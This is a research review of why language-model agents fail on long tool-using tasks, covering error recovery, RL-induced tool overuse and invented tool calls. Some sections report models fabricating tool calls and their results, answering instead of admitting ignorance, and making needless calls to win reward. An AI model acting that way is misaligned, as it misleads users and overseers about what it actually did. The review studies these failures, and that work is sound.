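Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure grows during a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last. Ord argued in a February 2026 post, cited in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), that the risk declines during a task. Results pooled over many tasks can show a decline even if the risk doesn't fall within any single task, because runs on the hardest tasks fail early and leave the easier ones. Researchers need repeated runs of the same task to tell whether its risk declines.

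### Errors without an error message

Whether an agent fixes an error depends a good deal on whether anything alerts it. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered when the software rejected an action, such as building on an invalid site. They had more trouble with details from documentation they had read much earlier, because forgetting those details produced no message. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly attributes failures on long tasks more to agents' inability to see their first error than to how often they make errors.

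Recovering from only some errors may help agents very little. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none, and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. Easy tasks probably make both recovery and completion more likely, so recovery may not account for the whole difference.

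Asking a model to review its own work does not reliably replace an error message. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. In one comparison, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a far more accurate model corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because the errors a strong model still makes are harder to fix.

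Errors can compound over a long task even when the training data have no gaps, but a model's failure to recover from them may well reflect missing data. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes how flawless trajectories leave out the situations that follow an early mistake. *ToolRLA* (2026) added examples of recovery. In about 5% of its SFT trajectories, the model calls a nonexistent tool, reads the error and picks a valid one. Invented calls fell from about 8% after SFT to under 1% after RL, but the system also listed the valid tools in every prompt and checked every call, so the contribution of the examples is unknown.

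### Ordinary mistakes with familiar tools

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 trajectories by hand from three models, 30 per model on each of ten tasks. The tasks involved creating files, copying lines of text, analysing spreadsheets and querying databases. The software for these tasks is among the most common in training text, yet even the best model, DeepSeek V3.1, failed about a third of its attempts at some tasks.

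Some failures came from avoiding tools. When the task was to count the customers in a spreadsheet and average their ages, Granite 4 Small failed all 30 times. It read the file and estimated the answers instead of using its Python tool. Other failures came from irrelevant information. One database question needed only three of the six tables, and the order amounts already gave the revenue. In 10 of 30 attempts, DeepSeek V3.1 multiplied those amounts by prices from a table it did not need.

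Models also made mistakes in the last step of otherwise correct work. In 3 of 30 attempts, DeepSeek V3.1 found the right lines of text but dropped their full stops when it wrote them to a file. Llama 4 Maverick computed a correct total but saved it as 306765, although the instructions required a decimal point. Its closing message gave the figure as 306765.0.

Granite tended to guess the names of database tables before looking at them, and it answered one question correctly in 13 of 30 attempts. With a single added instruction to inspect the database's structure first, it answered correctly in 30 of 30. Granite could already inspect a database, so it did not need more examples to learn how, though more examples might have taught it to do so unprompted.

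Roig considers recovery from errors the main difference between the models. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 92.2% on the full benchmark, while the older DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture, scored 59.4%. Roig attributes the improvement to the newer model's reinforcement learning. This is evidence that training matters, but not that coverage of particular tools matters, because the new training could have improved general habits such as checking a result of zero that looks wrong. All three models date from 2025 and ran without extended reasoning, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

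Other evidence points to mistakes that familiarity does not remove. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, guessing made up a similar share of failures whether or not agents had trained in the search environment. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 runs by coding agents, whose work is among the best covered in training, and found hallucinated tool calls in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones.

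### What went wrong on ToolAlpaca

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, tested small models with simulated users who leave out details, such as the date of a flight to Sydney. An agent that makes up the date has supplied an ungrounded parameter. Only about 2% of runs succeeded on 200 scenarios from the 2023 ToolAlpaca dataset. Of the failed runs, 27% contained an ungrounded parameter or a wrong tool. Most failures came from other problems, including malformed calls, invented tools, refusals to make a required call, and values of the wrong type.

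The remaining 73% may also be related to training data, since an unfamiliar format can cause malformed calls and invented tools. With so many other failures, though, a developer may gain little from removing one kind of error. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh added a detector that blocked ungrounded calls and identified the faulty parameter. The share of correct parameters rose from 52.5% to 66.8%, but the success rate stayed at about 2%. ToolAlpaca runs averaged 12.4 turns, which left many chances for other errors.

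The results also do not show that unfamiliar tools caused the low success rate on ToolAlpaca. Without the detector, the agent succeeded in 16.4% of runs on the scenarios used to train the detector, but in only 2% on ToolAlpaca. ToolAlpaca was unfamiliar to the detector, but the agent had received no new training on either set of tasks. The drop is therefore more likely to come from harder tasks.

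### Rewards that teach needless calls

Reinforcement learning can also create tool errors. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, explain how with a simple condition. If R is the reward for a correct answer, C the cost of each option and λ the weight that training gives to cost, calling a tool pays when

$$P_{\text{tool}} - P_{\text{memory}} > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,(C_{\text{tool}} - C_{\text{memory}})$$

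The left side is how much the tool improves the chance of a correct answer. When the reward includes no penalty for tool calls, λ is zero, and an improvement of a hundredth of a percentage point is enough to justify a call.

During RL with such a reward, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem. Zeng and colleagues then continued training with 0.05 deducted from the reward for each call in a correct attempt. On three mathematics tests, the resulting model averaged 1.7 rounds, compared with 5.1 for the model trained without the deduction, and was about one point less accurate.

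Training without a penalty for tool calls does not always increase tool use. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one call per question, while rewarding any tool call led to many redundant calls. GRPO rewards a successful attempt as a whole, so it also reinforces any needless calls in that attempt.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Spurious Tool Use* by adding a false clue to the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which do not. In some runs, they added a meaningless tag resembling a web index number to every factual question. They then gave the models school mathematics problems with and without the tag.

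| Training | Problems with a search, no tag (%) | Problems with a search, tag added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No tags | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Tags on factual questions | 0.9 | 40.1 |
| Tags, plus a penalty for unnecessary calls | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A search on a mathematics problem seldom spoils the answer, so a reward for correct answers hardly discourages it. The penalty, which relied on another model's judgement of whether each call was necessary, removed the habit. A change in the data also removed it. With a different clue, the effect was 11.7 points on harder mathematics when 80% of the clue's appearances were on search questions, and zero when 70% were. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Changing either the reward or the data was enough to fix the failure, so it makes little sense to treat only one of them as the cause.

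### Reasoning and invented tools

The same kind of reward can teach a model to invent a tool. For example, a model might make eight attempts at a question that needs a tool it does not have. In seven, it admits that it cannot find out. In the eighth, it pretends to call a tool, makes up the result and happens to be right. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the GRPO formula gives the made-up answer an advantage of about +2.47 and each admission about −0.35. Ravikumar (2026) argues more generally in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that models learn to answer even when they don't know, because training rewards and leaderboards give no credit for declining.

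*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models invent or misuse tools when the one they need is missing. The test covers 296 tools. In one version the model has no tools, and in the other only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Invention or misuse, no tools (%) | Invention or misuse, irrelevant tool (%) | Reward on ordinary tool tasks |
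|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| RL without a reasoning step | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| RL with a reasoning step | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| The same, then trained to prefer honest responses | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

RL on school mathematics, with no tools in the data, also raised both rates. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with reasoning. However, the model that reasoned also learned far more from its training, as the last column shows, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of successful RL. In the irrelevant-tool test, the prompt for reasoning models also included an instruction to think and then call functions, which may have encouraged some of the calls. Switching on reasoning in the newer Qwen3-8B had a smaller effect, raising the rates from 4.1% to 5.4% and from 36.2% to 56.8%.

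Missing data could also contribute to this because the training, like that in Lv and colleagues' RL experiment, included no tasks that the model should decline.

Later results do not all agree. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) compared two versions of a model that operates a computer. The version that reasons before acting invented no tool names, while the other invented 97, all in two tasks. In *ToolRLA*, invented calls became rarer during RL. Neither study is a direct retest, because both gave their agents suitable tools for at least some of the work. An agent may learn to use its available tools more accurately but still invent one when the right tool is missing.

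### A test that separates the causes

Researchers could separate the effect of missing data from other causes by training two copies of one model. One copy practises with, say, a calendar tool. The other gets the same amount of practice on equally hard tasks with other tools. Both then take tests with the calendar tool in its familiar form and in a changed form, such as a new call format. If S is a success rate, the comparison is

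$$D = (S_{\text{with, familiar}} - S_{\text{without, familiar}}) - (S_{\text{with, changed}} - S_{\text{without, changed}})$$

Each bracketed term is the gain from covering the tool in the training data, and D is how much of that gain depends on the familiar form. The success rates below are invented.

| Trained with the tool: familiar, changed (%) | Trained without it: familiar, changed (%) | Gains | D | Likely explanation |
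|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 62 | 60, 60 | 30 and 2 | 28 | Missing data caused failures, but practice helped only with the familiar form |
| 90, 70 | 60, 40 | 30 and 30 | 0 | Missing data caused failures, practice carried over, and the changed form is harder |
| 90, 45 | 60, 60 | 30 and −15 | 45 | Practice with one form made the model worse at the other |
| 62, 61 | 60, 60 | 2 and 1 | 1 | Most failures have another cause |

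In the second row, the trained copy's success rate falls from 90% to 70%, and the untrained copy's falls just as far, so the new format is harder for both. A researcher who tested only the trained copy might blame the drop on the format being unfamiliar. Gu and colleagues' renaming test in ALFWorld resembles the third row, since training helped with the old names and hurt with the new ones.

Practice helps on the familiar tasks, but the trained copy still fails 10% of them, and the tool's absence from training cannot explain those failures. To test whether the reward explains them, the researchers could train a second pair of copies with a penalty for needless tool calls and credit for declining impossible tasks. For teams, they could repeat the test with one agent assigned to check the result.

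The test would need a newly written calendar tool, since nobody can remove an existing one from a model's pretraining. It would also need many tasks. With 400 tasks in each of the four conditions and success rates near 75%, chance alone could shift D by 8 or 9 points, and differences between training runs would add to that.

Long tasks need particular care because errors compound. Suppose practice raises the model's accuracy per step by one percentage point on both forms, from 98% to 99% on the familiar form and from 95% to 96% on the changed one. Over 50 steps, if any error fails the task, the success rate rises from 36% to 61% on the familiar form but only from 8% to 13% on the changed form. D is then about 19 points, even though practice improved accuracy per step equally on both forms. The researchers would therefore need to compare accuracy per step as well as task completion rates.
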